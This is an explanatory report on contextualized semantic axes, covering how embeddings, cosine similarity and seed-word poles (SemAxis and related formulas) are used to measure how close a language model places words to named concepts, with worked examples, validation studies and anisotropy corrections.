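# Contextualized semantic axes: measuring how close a language model's embeddings lie to a named concept

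## Word vectors, contextual embeddings and cosine similarity

A semantic axis is a direction between two opposed concepts, such as *ugly* and *beautiful*, in the numerical space where a language model represents words. Researchers use these axes to measure how close a model places a word or text to a named concept. Earlier studies used them to measure, for example, how strongly words are associated with social class or with gender stereotypes in stories. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, extended the technique to newer models that represent each mention of a word separately, so a researcher can test whether one mention of a word is closer to *beautiful* than another. Other researchers later adapted it to text that a language model writes while imitating a person.

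The method needs a list of numbers for every word or text, and a formula for comparing two such lists.

### Counting neighbours and comparing the counts

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) by which a model represents a word, a sentence or a text. The idea that such a list could capture meaning goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. This is the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never met the word, but finds it next to "garlic", "rice" and "delicious", and has seen "spinach" and "chard" in the same company, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

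A computer can imitate the guess by counting. Jurafsky and Martin give counts, from a corpus of Wikipedia text, of how often certain words occur near certain others. Three of their rows and three of their columns look like this:

| | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 60 | 19 |
| information | 3982 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is already a crude embedding with three dimensions. The full table would have a column for every word in the vocabulary, usually 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most cells would be zero.

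The standard way to compare two rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ with $n$ numbers each,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For "cherry" and "strawberry", the dot product is 8 × 0 + 442 × 60 + 25 × 19 = 26,995. The lengths are about 442.8 and 62.9, so the cosine is about 0.97. For "cherry" and "information", the dot product is larger, at 34,391, but the vector for "information" is about 3,982 long, so the cosine is only about 0.02.

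"Cherry" occurs near "pie" seven times as often as "strawberry" does, but the cosine between the two words' vectors is still close to 1, because dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only the proportions between the numbers in each. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Counts are never negative, so the cosine between two rows of counts cannot fall below 0. The embeddings that neural networks learn also contain negative numbers, so their cosines can take any value from −1 to 1.

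### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Learned embeddings are much shorter than rows of counts. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting words instead of counting co-occurrences. In one version, a simple network averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, and predicts the missing word from the average. The other version, skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the predictions, and words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors of a few hundred numbers. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) achieved a similar result by fitting short vectors directly to the co-occurrence counts of a whole corpus.

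Both methods produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) compares them to a lookup table and notes that the single entry for "get" has to cover about thirty meanings.

In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) show that the nearest neighbours of the GloVe vector for "play" mostly relate to sport. They include "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", and none of the top neighbours relate to theatre. Their model, ELMo, computes a contextual embedding, a vector for one occurrence of a word that changes with the surrounding words. They took the ELMo vector of "play" from a sentence about a baseball player's spectacular play on a grounder and searched a collection of other sentences for the closest occurrence, which was in a sentence praising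 a young player's "all-round excellent play". When they started from a sentence in which Olivia de Havilland signs up for a Broadway play, the closest occurrence was in a sentence about actors with good parts in a successful play.

Two examples are weak evidence, so Peters and colleagues also ran a standard test in which a program picks the right dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. ELMo's vectors scored 69.0 out of 100, compared with 65.9 for a program that always picks the first sense listed. The gain is modest, so it would be wrong to treat a contextual embedding as a reliable label for a word's sense.

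Contextual embeddings make it possible to compare a word's vectors from different sentences. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* reports the cosines between such vectors for ambiguous words, as a measure of how similar a word's senses are in the model. With static embeddings this cosine is always 1, because a word has the same vector in every sentence.

### Layers and word pieces

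*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the model that Lucy and colleagues use for their axes. To turn text into vectors, the program first cuts it into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entry, while a rarer word may need several pieces. The program looks up a starting vector for each piece in a table, then adds a vector for the piece's position in the text and another for which of two input sentences it belongs to. At this point, "play" still has the same table entry in every sentence.

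The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per piece and replaces it with a new one that blends information from that piece with information from the rest of the text. The smaller version of BERT (BERT-base) has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. The model learned how to blend this information from a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Devlin and colleagues selected 15 per cent of the pieces at random, hid most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides.

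Each layer of the model gives an occurrence its own contextual embedding, so the researcher has to choose which layers to use. The layers carry different information. In ELMo, which has two, the upper layer was better at telling word senses apart (69.0 against 67.4), while the lower one was slightly better at identifying parts of speech. Devlin and colleagues compared several choices for finding names of people and places in news text. The starting vectors alone scored 91.0, the last layer 94.9, and the last four layers joined end to end 96.1. Lucy and colleagues also join the last four, reasoning that these layers tend to carry more context-specific information. With BERT-base, that gives 3,072 numbers per occurrence.

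When the program splits a word into pieces, each piece has its own vector, but the method needs one vector for the whole word. Lucy and colleagues average the pieces' vectors, number by number, and do the same for two-word terms.

### One vector for a whole text

A simple way to get a sentence vector is to average the vectors of all the pieces in the sentence. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested this on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness from 0 to 5, measuring how well the cosine between two sentence vectors reproduced the ranking. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, while averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore context, scored 61.32. Another common method, using only the vector of the special marker that BERT places at the start of every input, scored 29.19. Contextual vectors may well contain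 more information than static ones, but nothing in BERT's original training makes the cosine between two sentence vectors a sensible measure of relatedness.

Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained BERT further to produce sentence vectors that can be compared by cosine. Two copies of BERT with the same weights each read one sentence of a pair and average their output vectors. A small classifier takes both averages and the difference between them, and predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. After training on about a million such pairs, the classifier is discarded, leaving a sentence encoder, a model that gives one vector for a whole text. Its agreement with the human ratings rose to 74.89.

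Similarity scores still depend on how the encoder was trained. In a second experiment, Reimers and Gurevych used pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments count as similar only if they make the same claim for the same reason. When the training data covered all three topics, agreement with human judgement was 74.13. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, it fell to 50.65. A similar drop could occur when a researcher measures political text with a general-purpose sentence encoder.

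### Encoder and generator

In this report, "encoder" and "generator" name roles in a measurement. The encoder is the model whose embeddings the researcher uses to measure, and the generator is the language model whose outputs the researcher studies. In the technical literature, "encoder" often names a type of network instead. Devlin and colleagues note that a Transformer that uses context from both sides, as BERT does, is usually called a Transformer encoder, while the version that uses only the words to the left is called a decoder because it can generate text.

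The same model can write text and embed it, because a text-generating model also computes a vector for every piece at every layer. In a left-to-right model, though, these vectors contain nothing from later words, so in "the bank of the river" the vector for "bank" is unaffected by "river". Often two models are used instead, with a chat model writing a paragraph and a sentence encoder from another laboratory converting it into a vector.

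In that arrangement, the generator affects the calculation only through the words it produced. The encoder returns the same vector for a given sentence whether a chat model or a person wrote it, and a different encoder may well return a different vector. A cosine therefore primarily describes how one encoder represents one text. Researchers have to compare many of the generator's outputs under different prompts to learn about its habits, and they need vectors from inside the generator to support a claim about how it represents a concept.

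### Why one similarity is hard to read

Cosine similarity has no fixed value that indicates unrelated words. If an encoder gives a cosine of 0.4 between a mention of a nurse and the word "caring", that number alone does not show that the mention is fairly caring. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) recall from earlier work that most word vectors in many models lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated words have a high cosine.

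Nastase and Merlo question whether closeness shows shared content at all. They computed several vectors for the same sentence, including the average of its pieces' vectors and the vector of its opening marker, and tested each on 216 linguistic tasks. In two of the four models they examined, the average and the marker vector were almost at right angles but performed about equally well. In a third, RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together but performed very differently. The finding shows that two vectors can hold much the same information even when their cosine is near zero. It does not show that a sentence encoder's cosines are uninformative, because none of the four models had been through the kind of training that Reimers and Gurevych devised.

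Opposites appear in much the same sentences, and Lucy and colleagues note that a word's nearest neighbour can be its own antonym. A word can therefore have equally high similarity to "beautiful" and "ugly", so we can infer little about beauty from its similarity to "beautiful" until we also know its similarity to "ugly".

Comparing one concept with another removes what the two have in common. Pennington and colleagues demonstrate this with co-occurrence counts for "ice" and "steam". "Water" occurs near "ice" about sixteen times as often as "solid" does, though water is just as related to steam, so the counts for "ice" alone are misleading. Dividing each word's frequency near "ice" by its frequency near "steam" corrects this. The ratio is 8.9 for "solid" and 0.085 for "gas", but close to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both words, and for "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither.

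Among vectors, the counterpart of this division is subtraction. Pennington and colleagues start from such ratios and look for word vectors whose differences reproduce them. From this they derive that the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector should equal the logarithm of the probability of finding that neighbour near the word. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

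$$(w_{\text{ice}}-w_{\text{steam}})\cdot \tilde w_k=\log\frac{P(k\mid \text{ice})}{P(k\mid \text{steam})}$$

where $\tilde w_k$ is the vector of the neighbouring word $k$. "Solid" then scores about 2.2, "gas" about −2.5, and "water" and "fashion" lie near zero. A semantic axis is a difference vector of this sort, with a set of words at each end. The derivation holds for GloVe's own training objective and carries no guarantee for BERT, whose vectors come from a different procedure, so whether subtraction works there is a matter for experiment.

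Even when a word's embedding is clearly closer to one end of an axis than the other, this doesn't show how the word is associated with that end. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish similarity from relatedness. Coffee and cups are not similar, but the words are related because they often occur together. When Lucy and colleagues compared health occupations with their axes, the highest-ranked end was the one containing "unhealthy", "pathologic" and "asthmatic". Doctors work with unhealthy people but are not especially unhealthy themselves, and the vectors reflect that association as readily as they would reflect a trait of the doctors.

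## Building an axis from two sets of opposed words

Psychologists placed words between opposites long before word vectors existed. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people rate words on seven-step scales between two adjectives, such as sweet–sour or rugged–delicate. A respondent might judge whether "dictator" is closer to "smooth" or to "rough". Turney and Littman recount in *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003) that three factors accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. The strongest was evaluation, which went with scales such as good–bad, beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel. The other two were potency (strong–weak, large–small) and activity (active–passive, fast–slow).

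A semantic axis produces a similar rating without respondents. The researcher picks seed words for each end of the scale, such as "beautiful" and "lovely" against "ugly" and "hideous", and averages the embeddings at each end to get two poles. Subtracting one pole from the other gives the axis. A word's axis score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the axis.

*The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) points out that a model trained on books from the 1900s can score words on any scale a researcher thinks of later, even though readers from that period can no longer be interviewed. Osgood's method requires a survey of living people, with a separate question for every word on every scale.

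They also doubt that three dimensions are enough. In 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, their axes for gender, race and class explain 0.57, 0.48 and 0.47 per cent of the variance among words, and the best single direction explains only 3.65 per cent. Any one axis therefore leaves out nearly all of what a word's vector contains. These figures don't contradict Osgood, because his factors summarise ratings on scales that his group chose, while the variance among embeddings includes everything that distinguishes one word from another.

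### Three formulas

Let $x$ be the vector of the word in question, $p_1,\dots,p_n$ the vectors of the seed words at one end of the scale, and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ those at the other end.

Turney and Littman wanted a program that could tell words of praise from words of criticism. They add up a word's associations with seven positive words (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and subtract its associations with seven negative ones (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior):

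$$s_1(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A(x,p_i)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}A(x,t_j)$$

Here $A$ can be any measure of association. Their main choice, pointwise mutual information, needs no vectors. It is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were unrelated. They estimated it from the hit counts of AltaVista, a search engine that could find pages where two words stood within ten words of each other. On 3,596 words that a standard lexicon labels positive or negative, the sign of the score was right 82.8 per cent of the time, rising to 95.5 per cent on the half of the words with the strongest scores. They also tried the cosine between compressed rows of word counts. On a corpus of only about ten million words, the cosine was right 65.3 per cent of the time and mutual information 61.3 per cent.

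An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, subtract first and compare afterwards. They average the seed vectors at each end to get the poles $P$ and $T$, and take the cosine between the word and the difference of the poles:

$$s_2(x)=\cos(x,\,P-T),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\quad T=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}t_j$$

Kozlowski and colleagues start from word analogies. In many embedding spaces, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which suggests that "woman" minus "man" is a step in the direction of gender. "She" minus "he" and "her" minus "him" should be steps in roughly the same direction, so they match the seed words in pairs and average the differences:

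$$s_3(x)=\cos\!\left(x,\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-t_i)\right)$$

The second and third formulas, $s_2$ and $s_3$, are identical when they use the same seed vectors and the same number of words at each end, because the average of $n$ differences equals the difference of the two averages. The choice of pairs doesn't change the result: if "he" were matched with "her" and "him" with "she", each vector would still enter the sum once with the same sign. Pairing does help the researcher choose words, because each seed needs a counterpart that differs from it mainly in the concept of interest.

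The first formula also gives the same ranking under certain conditions. If $A$ is the cosine, every seed vector has length 1 and both ends have $n$ words, then

$$s_1(x)=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\cdot\Big(\sum_i p_i-\sum_i t_i\Big)=n\,\lVert P-T\rVert\,\cos(x,\,P-T)$$

The factor $n\lVert P-T\rVert$ is the same for every word, so it changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of the words. Lucy and colleagues adopted the SemAxis formula for their contextual axes partly because it contrasts two concepts before comparing a word with them, whereas Turney and Littman's formula contrasts them afterward. This difference doesn't affect how words rank on a single axis when the formulas use cosines and equal-length seeds.

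When these conditions fail, the formulas can disagree. Sums favour the end with more seed words. If an encoder gives every pair of words a cosine of at least 0.4, a neutral word with a cosine of 0.4 to each of ten positive and five negative seeds scores 4 − 2 = 2 under the first formula, only because there are more positive seeds. Averaging the similarities at each end removes this problem. In the SemAxis formula, a seed word with a long vector shifts its pole more than one with a short vector. Kozlowski and colleagues avoid this by first scaling every word vector to length 1. The formulas can also rank a word's scores across axes differently, because $s_2$ and $s_3$ divide by the distance between the poles and $s_1$ does not.

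### Close to both poles, or to neither

The effect of dividing by the distance between the poles becomes clearer when we write the axis score in terms of the two similarities it combines. The dot product of $x$ with $P-T$ is $x\cdot P-x\cdot T$, and each of these is a product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$x\cdot(P-T)=\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert P\rVert\cos(x,P)-\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert\cos(x,T)$$

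Dividing both sides by $\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert P-T\rVert$ gives

$$\cos(x,\,P-T)=\frac{\lVert P\rVert\cos(x,P)-\lVert T\rVert\cos(x,T)}{\lVert P-T\rVert}$$

Take two poles in three dimensions, $P=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and $T=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.96. The axis is $(0.2,\,-0.2,\,0)$, with a length of about 0.283. Four vectors then score as follows:

| Vector | Similarity to $P$ | Similarity to $T$ | Axis score |
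|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| $P$ itself | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| (0.707, 0.707, 0) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth vectors have the same axis score, but the third is almost identical to both poles and the fourth has nothing in common with either. If the poles stood for "hot" and "cold", the third vector might belong to "temperature" and the fourth to "Tuesday". A mark in the middle of one of Osgood's scales is ambiguous in the same way, since a rater may put it there for something both sweet and sour or for something with no taste.

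Real axes also have this problem. Kozlowski and colleagues find that "soccer" is nearly at right angles to their gender axis, while "softball" and "tennis" fall on the feminine side and "hockey", "boxing" and "baseball" on the masculine side. They take the soccer result to mean that soccer has no strong gender association. It could also mean that soccer is strongly associated with both men and women, and the axis score alone is not enough to tell which is true.

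In the second row of the table, the pole $P$ scores only 0.14 on its own axis, far below $(1, 0, 0)$, even though that vector is less similar to $P$ than $P$ is to itself. The subtraction removes what $P$ shares with $T$, which is most of $P$. For poles of length 1 with a cosine of $c$ between them, a pole's score on its own axis is $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, so two poles with a cosine of 0.7 score about 0.39 and −0.39. A vector with a high axis score therefore leans one way along the line between the poles, but doesn't necessarily lie near either of them.

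A word can also be equally similar to both poles without scoring 0 if the poles differ in length. Doubling $P$ to $(1.6,\,1.2,\,0)$ changes none of the similarities in the table, but it raises the axis score of $(0.707,\,0.707,\,0)$ from 0 to 0.92. Differences in length can easily arise because an average is shorter when the vectors in it point in different directions. The average of two vectors of length 1 has length 1 if they are identical, but 0.71 if they are at right angles. A pole built from near-synonyms therefore tends to outweigh one built from loosely related words.

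*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a study of race dimensions in word embeddings, criticises difference axes for assuming that the poles are symmetrical and equally informative. For example, if writers mention race mainly when a person is not white, the words at the white end could carry less information about who is being described.

Researchers should therefore report $\cos(x,P)$ and $\cos(x,T)$ alongside the axis score. These two numbers show whether a word with a score near zero is close to both poles or to neither, and whether a score changed because the word moved towards one pole or away from the other.

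### SemAxis and its 732 axes

Most researchers build an axis for a concept they already have in mind. An and colleagues wanted many axes they could apply to any body of text, because words have different connotations in different communities. For example, "soft" may be a criticism when people discuss sport and a compliment when they discuss toy animals.

They started with every pair of words labeled as antonyms in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. They removed phrases and words from other languages, and dropped pairs that repeated another pair with a synonym, such as "empower–forbid" when "empower–prohibit" was already included. They then asked crowdworkers whether the two words in each pair have opposite meanings, and kept the pairs on which a majority agreed that they do. Most of the rejected pairs were mistakes in the database, such as "5" and "3" or "have" and "has".

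Next, they removed pairs that were too similar to another pair, using a cosine threshold of 0.4. This excluded cases like "advisedly–accidentally" and "purposely–accidentally", whose cosine was 0.51. After they discarded words without a vector in the Google News embeddings, 732 pairs remained.

The average absolute cosine between two of these axes is 0.062, from which An and colleagues conclude that the axes cover diverse meanings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046. The axes don't repeat one another, but random axes would also pass this test, so it cannot show that each axis measures the concept in its name.

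An axis between two single words depends heavily on the choice of words. To make it more robust, An and colleagues take each seed word and its $l$ nearest neighbours, and average all $l+1$ vectors to get the pole.

A model trained only on a small collection of text learns poor vectors, so An and colleagues train on a large general corpus first and then continue on the smaller one. During this second stage, the model learns how words are used in the smaller corpus but loses some general knowledge of language. The researchers therefore monitor its accuracy on a standard analogy test, and stop once accuracy has dropped by a set amount and the word scores on an axis have almost stopped changing.

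SemAxis was tested on sentiment, for which labelled word lists already exist. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 50 per cent. With ten hand-picked seed words at each end of the axis, SemAxis reached 92.2 per cent on standard English. Two other methods, both more elaborate, reached 91.0 and 88.4 per cent. One of them spreads sentiment through a network of neighbouring words.

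The same ten positive and ten negative words make 100 possible pairs, and An and colleagues built an axis from each pair to see how much the choice matters:

| Seed words | AUC |
|---|---|
| "good" and "bad" (best pair) | 92.4 |
| "happy" and "evil" (worst pair) | 67.2 |
| Average of the 100 single pairs | 78.2 |
| Average after adding ten neighbours to each word | 80.6 |
| Extreme words from the sentiment lexicon ANEW | 77.8 |
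| Extreme words from the sentiment lexicon LabMT | 67.5 |

"Happy" and "evil" are both loaded words, but they are not opposites. "Happy" describes a mood and "evil" describes moral character, so they differ in much besides sentiment.

Expansion raised the average by only 2.4 points and the worst result to a little over 71, well below what the twenty hand-picked words achieved together. The two lexicons did no better than an average single pair, even though people had rated their words for emotional tone. Adding more words therefore doesn't replace choosing them well. An and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other axes, since they build every axis the same way, but sentiment is unusually easy, with many unambiguous words to choose from.

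### Why opposites have neighbouring vectors

Expansion by nearest neighbours relies on the words closest to a seed having roughly the same meaning as the seed. This often fails for antonyms, because opposites occur in much the same sentences. "Hot" and "cold", for example, differ in one respect but both describe weather, water, food and drinks.

Two such words can be close together and still define a useful axis. Suppose, in a simple model, that the vector for "hot" is $s+d$ and the vector for "cold" is $s-d$, where $s$ represents temperature in general and $d$ represents the contrast. If $s$ and $d$ are perpendicular and $d$ is 0.42 times as long as $s$, the cosine between the two words is 0.7. Subtracting "cold" from "hot" cancels $s$ and leaves $2d$, so the axis contains only the contrast.

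Measurements partly support this picture. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, sorted the vocabularies of eleven language models into 40 clusters of similar words, using the vectors that the models look up before any layer adds context, and examined 231 pairs of antonyms. Pairs in the same cluster had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75, and pairs split between clusters had cosines of 0.40 to 0.50. Korun takes this gap as confirmation that a shared subject brings antonyms closer together, but some gap was inevitable because the clustering groups vectors that are close.

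Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, computed cosines for a large collection of antonym and synonym pairs in several embedding models, and the two distributions looked much alike. A high cosine therefore does little to show whether two words are synonyms or antonyms. Luisto also notes that earlier studies found no single direction in embedding space that represents oppositeness in general. The contrast between "hot" and "cold" lies in a different direction from the contrast between "rich" and "poor", so each concept needs its own axis.

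If a seed word's antonym is among its nearest neighbours, expansion can cancel the contrast it was meant to strengthen. Suppose the three words at one pole are "good", "bad" and some word $u$, and the three at the other are "bad", "good" and some word $v$. Then

$$P-T=\frac{g+b+u}{3}-\frac{b+g+v}{3}=\frac{u-v}{3}$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the vectors for "good" and "bad". Both original seeds have vanished, and the axis now measures whatever distinguishes the two leftover words.

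Words with several meanings cause another problem. One of the SemAxis axes has the seed words "green" and "experienced", with "green" meaning new to a job. Lucy and colleagues point out that the neighbours of the static vector for "green" include "red" but not "inexperienced". When ten neighbours are added, "green" is only one eleventh of its pole. If the rest are mostly colours, the axis will run from colours to experience, and a novice plumber may well score no closer to the "green" pole than a veteran. For this reason, Lucy and colleagues avoid nearest neighbours and take their seed words from WordNet, a database that records which adjectives are synonyms or antonyms.

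### How much the seed words matter

The difference between two poles is often fairly small, so quirks of individual seed words can account for much of it. Turney and Littman noticed this sensitivity before anyone built an axis from word2vec embeddings. They replaced each of their fourteen seeds with a word of similar frequency and the same positive or negative label in the lexicon. "Good" became "right", "excellent" became "commission", and "wrong" became "capital". The original words performed much better, both with search-engine counts and with vectors.

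They suspected that the connotations of the replacement words depend too much on context. "Capital" is negative in "capital offence" but harmless in almost every other context. To check, they asked 25 people to rate all 28 words from 1 (negative in almost all contexts) to 5 (positive in almost all contexts). The original positive and negative seeds averaged 4.5 and 1.4, while the replacements averaged 3.9 and 2.4. These ratings suggest that good seed words keep their connotation wherever they occur.

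Even unambiguous seeds can build a prejudice into the axis. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. One set for "ugliness" includes "fat", "chubby", "obese" and "wrinkled". A researcher who used those words as the ugly end of a beautiful–ugly axis would find that the corpus associates fat people with ugliness, but only because the seeds already contained that association. A set for "unpleasant" includes "divorce", "jail" and "poverty", which would affect the score of any group that news reports often mention alongside crime or hardship.

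Seven of the 18 papers took their seed words from earlier research on bias, and six took them from psychology or other social sciences. Antoniak and Mimno don't object to reusing lists, but they warn that a list that works for one body of text may not suit another, because its words may be rarer or have different meanings there.

To see how much the choice of list changes a result, they took six lists of words for women from earlier papers and measured how close each was to an average vector for unpleasantness. One list included "woman", "she" and "her", another "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and a third "nanny" and "socialite". The lists gave consistent results in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels. The results varied widely in embeddings trained on reviews of history books and biographies, and also varied in the much larger Google News embeddings. A claim that one corpus portrays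 women more negatively than another could therefore depend on which list the researcher picked.

Antoniak and Mimno also propose a check called coherence. They rank the whole vocabulary along the direction that the two seed sets define, then measure the gap between the two sets' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. Career words against family words score 0.933. A set of typically Black surnames against a set of typically white ones scores only 0.050, because both lists contain "Harris" and "Robinson".

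A low coherence score is a good reason to discard an axis, but a high score is only weak evidence that the axis is meaningful. An artificial axis between "mile, miles, yards, yard, feet" and "example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand" had the highest possible score, 1.000. The two sets are easy to separate, but they are not opposites, and the axis has no obvious meaning.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction study, lists three sources of instability that the original paper identified: which seeds the researcher selects, how similar those seeds are, and how the researcher orders and pairs them. Pairing affects one popular method, which uses principal component analysis to find the direction that best captures the differences within pairs, but it doesn't affect a plain average of differences, for the reason given above.

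When researchers work with pairs, they can test whether the difference between a new pair's vectors points the same way as the other pairs' differences. The tutorial *Juxtaposing "Anchor" Terms* does this with a score called PairDir. It cites "Forging Better Axes" (2023), in which Boutyline and Johnston evaluate ways of improving such axes. The tutorial tests random pairs as additions to an existing set of seeds. The best pair, "vomitous–dense", scores 0.057, and the tutorial rejects them all. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes another reliability score for seed lists.

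To find out how much an axis score depends on the seed words, a researcher has to rebuild the axis with different lists and report the spread. The usual margin of error measures only how much the score depends on the particular texts. To calculate it, Kozlowski and colleagues recommend drawing 20 random samples of the corpus, training a new model on each, and building the axis from the same seed words every time. The second-lowest and second-highest scores are then the limits of a 90 per cent interval.

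### Comparing axis scores with people's ratings

Kozlowski and colleagues tested their axes against a survey much like Osgood's. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including foods, sports, occupations and first names, from 0 to 100 on scales for gender, race and class. They built each axis from several pairs of opposites and, in four sets of embeddings, measured how well the axis scores correlated with the average ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

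The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.90 for gender and between 0.40 and 0.60 for class. For race they ranged from 0.70 with Google News to 0.17 with embeddings trained on digitised books. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the books, many of them technical or scientific, contain fewer racial associations than the news. They had also converted the text to lower case, which left them with four pairs of seed words for race instead of six.

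The agreement with the survey is probably better than it would be for ordinary words, because Kozlowski and colleagues chose words that differ strongly on the scales. For instance, they took the first names from lists of names that best predict whether a child is Black or white. On the race scale, the Google News axis put pairs of first names in the same order as the survey 100 per cent of the time, but pairs of clothing items only 51.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The people surveyed also barely distinguished the clothes by race. An axis can evidently separate words with strong associations, but small differences between axis scores may well be meaningless.

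Other comparisons also find that the method works better for some concepts than for others. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared publicly available embeddings, on seventeen dimensions, with surveys of beliefs about kinds of people. The two matched closely on average, but again much better for gender than for race. *Semantic projection* (Grand et al., 2018) applied the approach to people's knowledge of objects, using scales for properties such as size, danger and speed.

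Agreement with a survey shows that an axis reflects what people associate with a word, which can differ from the facts. For example, historians trace techno music partly to Black artists in Detroit in the 1980s, but both the survey and the Google News axis place techno towards the white end of the race scale.

If human ratings are available, researchers can use them to build the axis as well as to test it. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, report that seed words alone do not always produce a good axis. They combined seed-based axes with people's ratings of where words fall on a scale, and tested the result on size, danger, formality and complexity. The predictions improved markedly, especially where the seeds had worked badly. Kozlowski and colleagues similarly considered weighting each pair of seed words by how well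 it predicts survey answers, but decided against it for their historical work because readers from 1900 cannot be surveyed.

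## What distorts cosine similarity in contextual embeddings, and the corrections

An axis built from contextual embeddings uses the same formula as one built from static embeddings, but in many models the contextual vectors lie in a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy. As a result, even a word that leans towards neither pole can have an axis score well above 0.

### A narrow cone of vectors

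In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen word occurrences. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo were also more anisotropic in their higher layers, with some exceptions. For example, BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last.

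The average cosine between random words is a baseline for interpreting other similarities. Suppose two occurrences of "dog" have a cosine of 0.95. If random words average 0, the model barely distinguishes the two contexts, but if they average 0.99, the two occurrences are less similar than random words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average from the similarities measured in that layer. This makes layers easier to compare, but it doesn't spread out the vectors themselves.

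### A few dimensions account for most of the cosine

The crowding could come from a slight lean in all 768 dimensions or from extreme values in a few. To find out, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per dimension:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Each term is an average over 500,000 random pairs of word pieces from Wikipedia. The table gives the share of the average cosine from the single largest dimension. XLNet is another language model of the same period.

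| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% |

A single dimension with large values can give two vectors a high cosine even if they are orthogonal in the other dimensions. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100, and each has a length of √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first dimension, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

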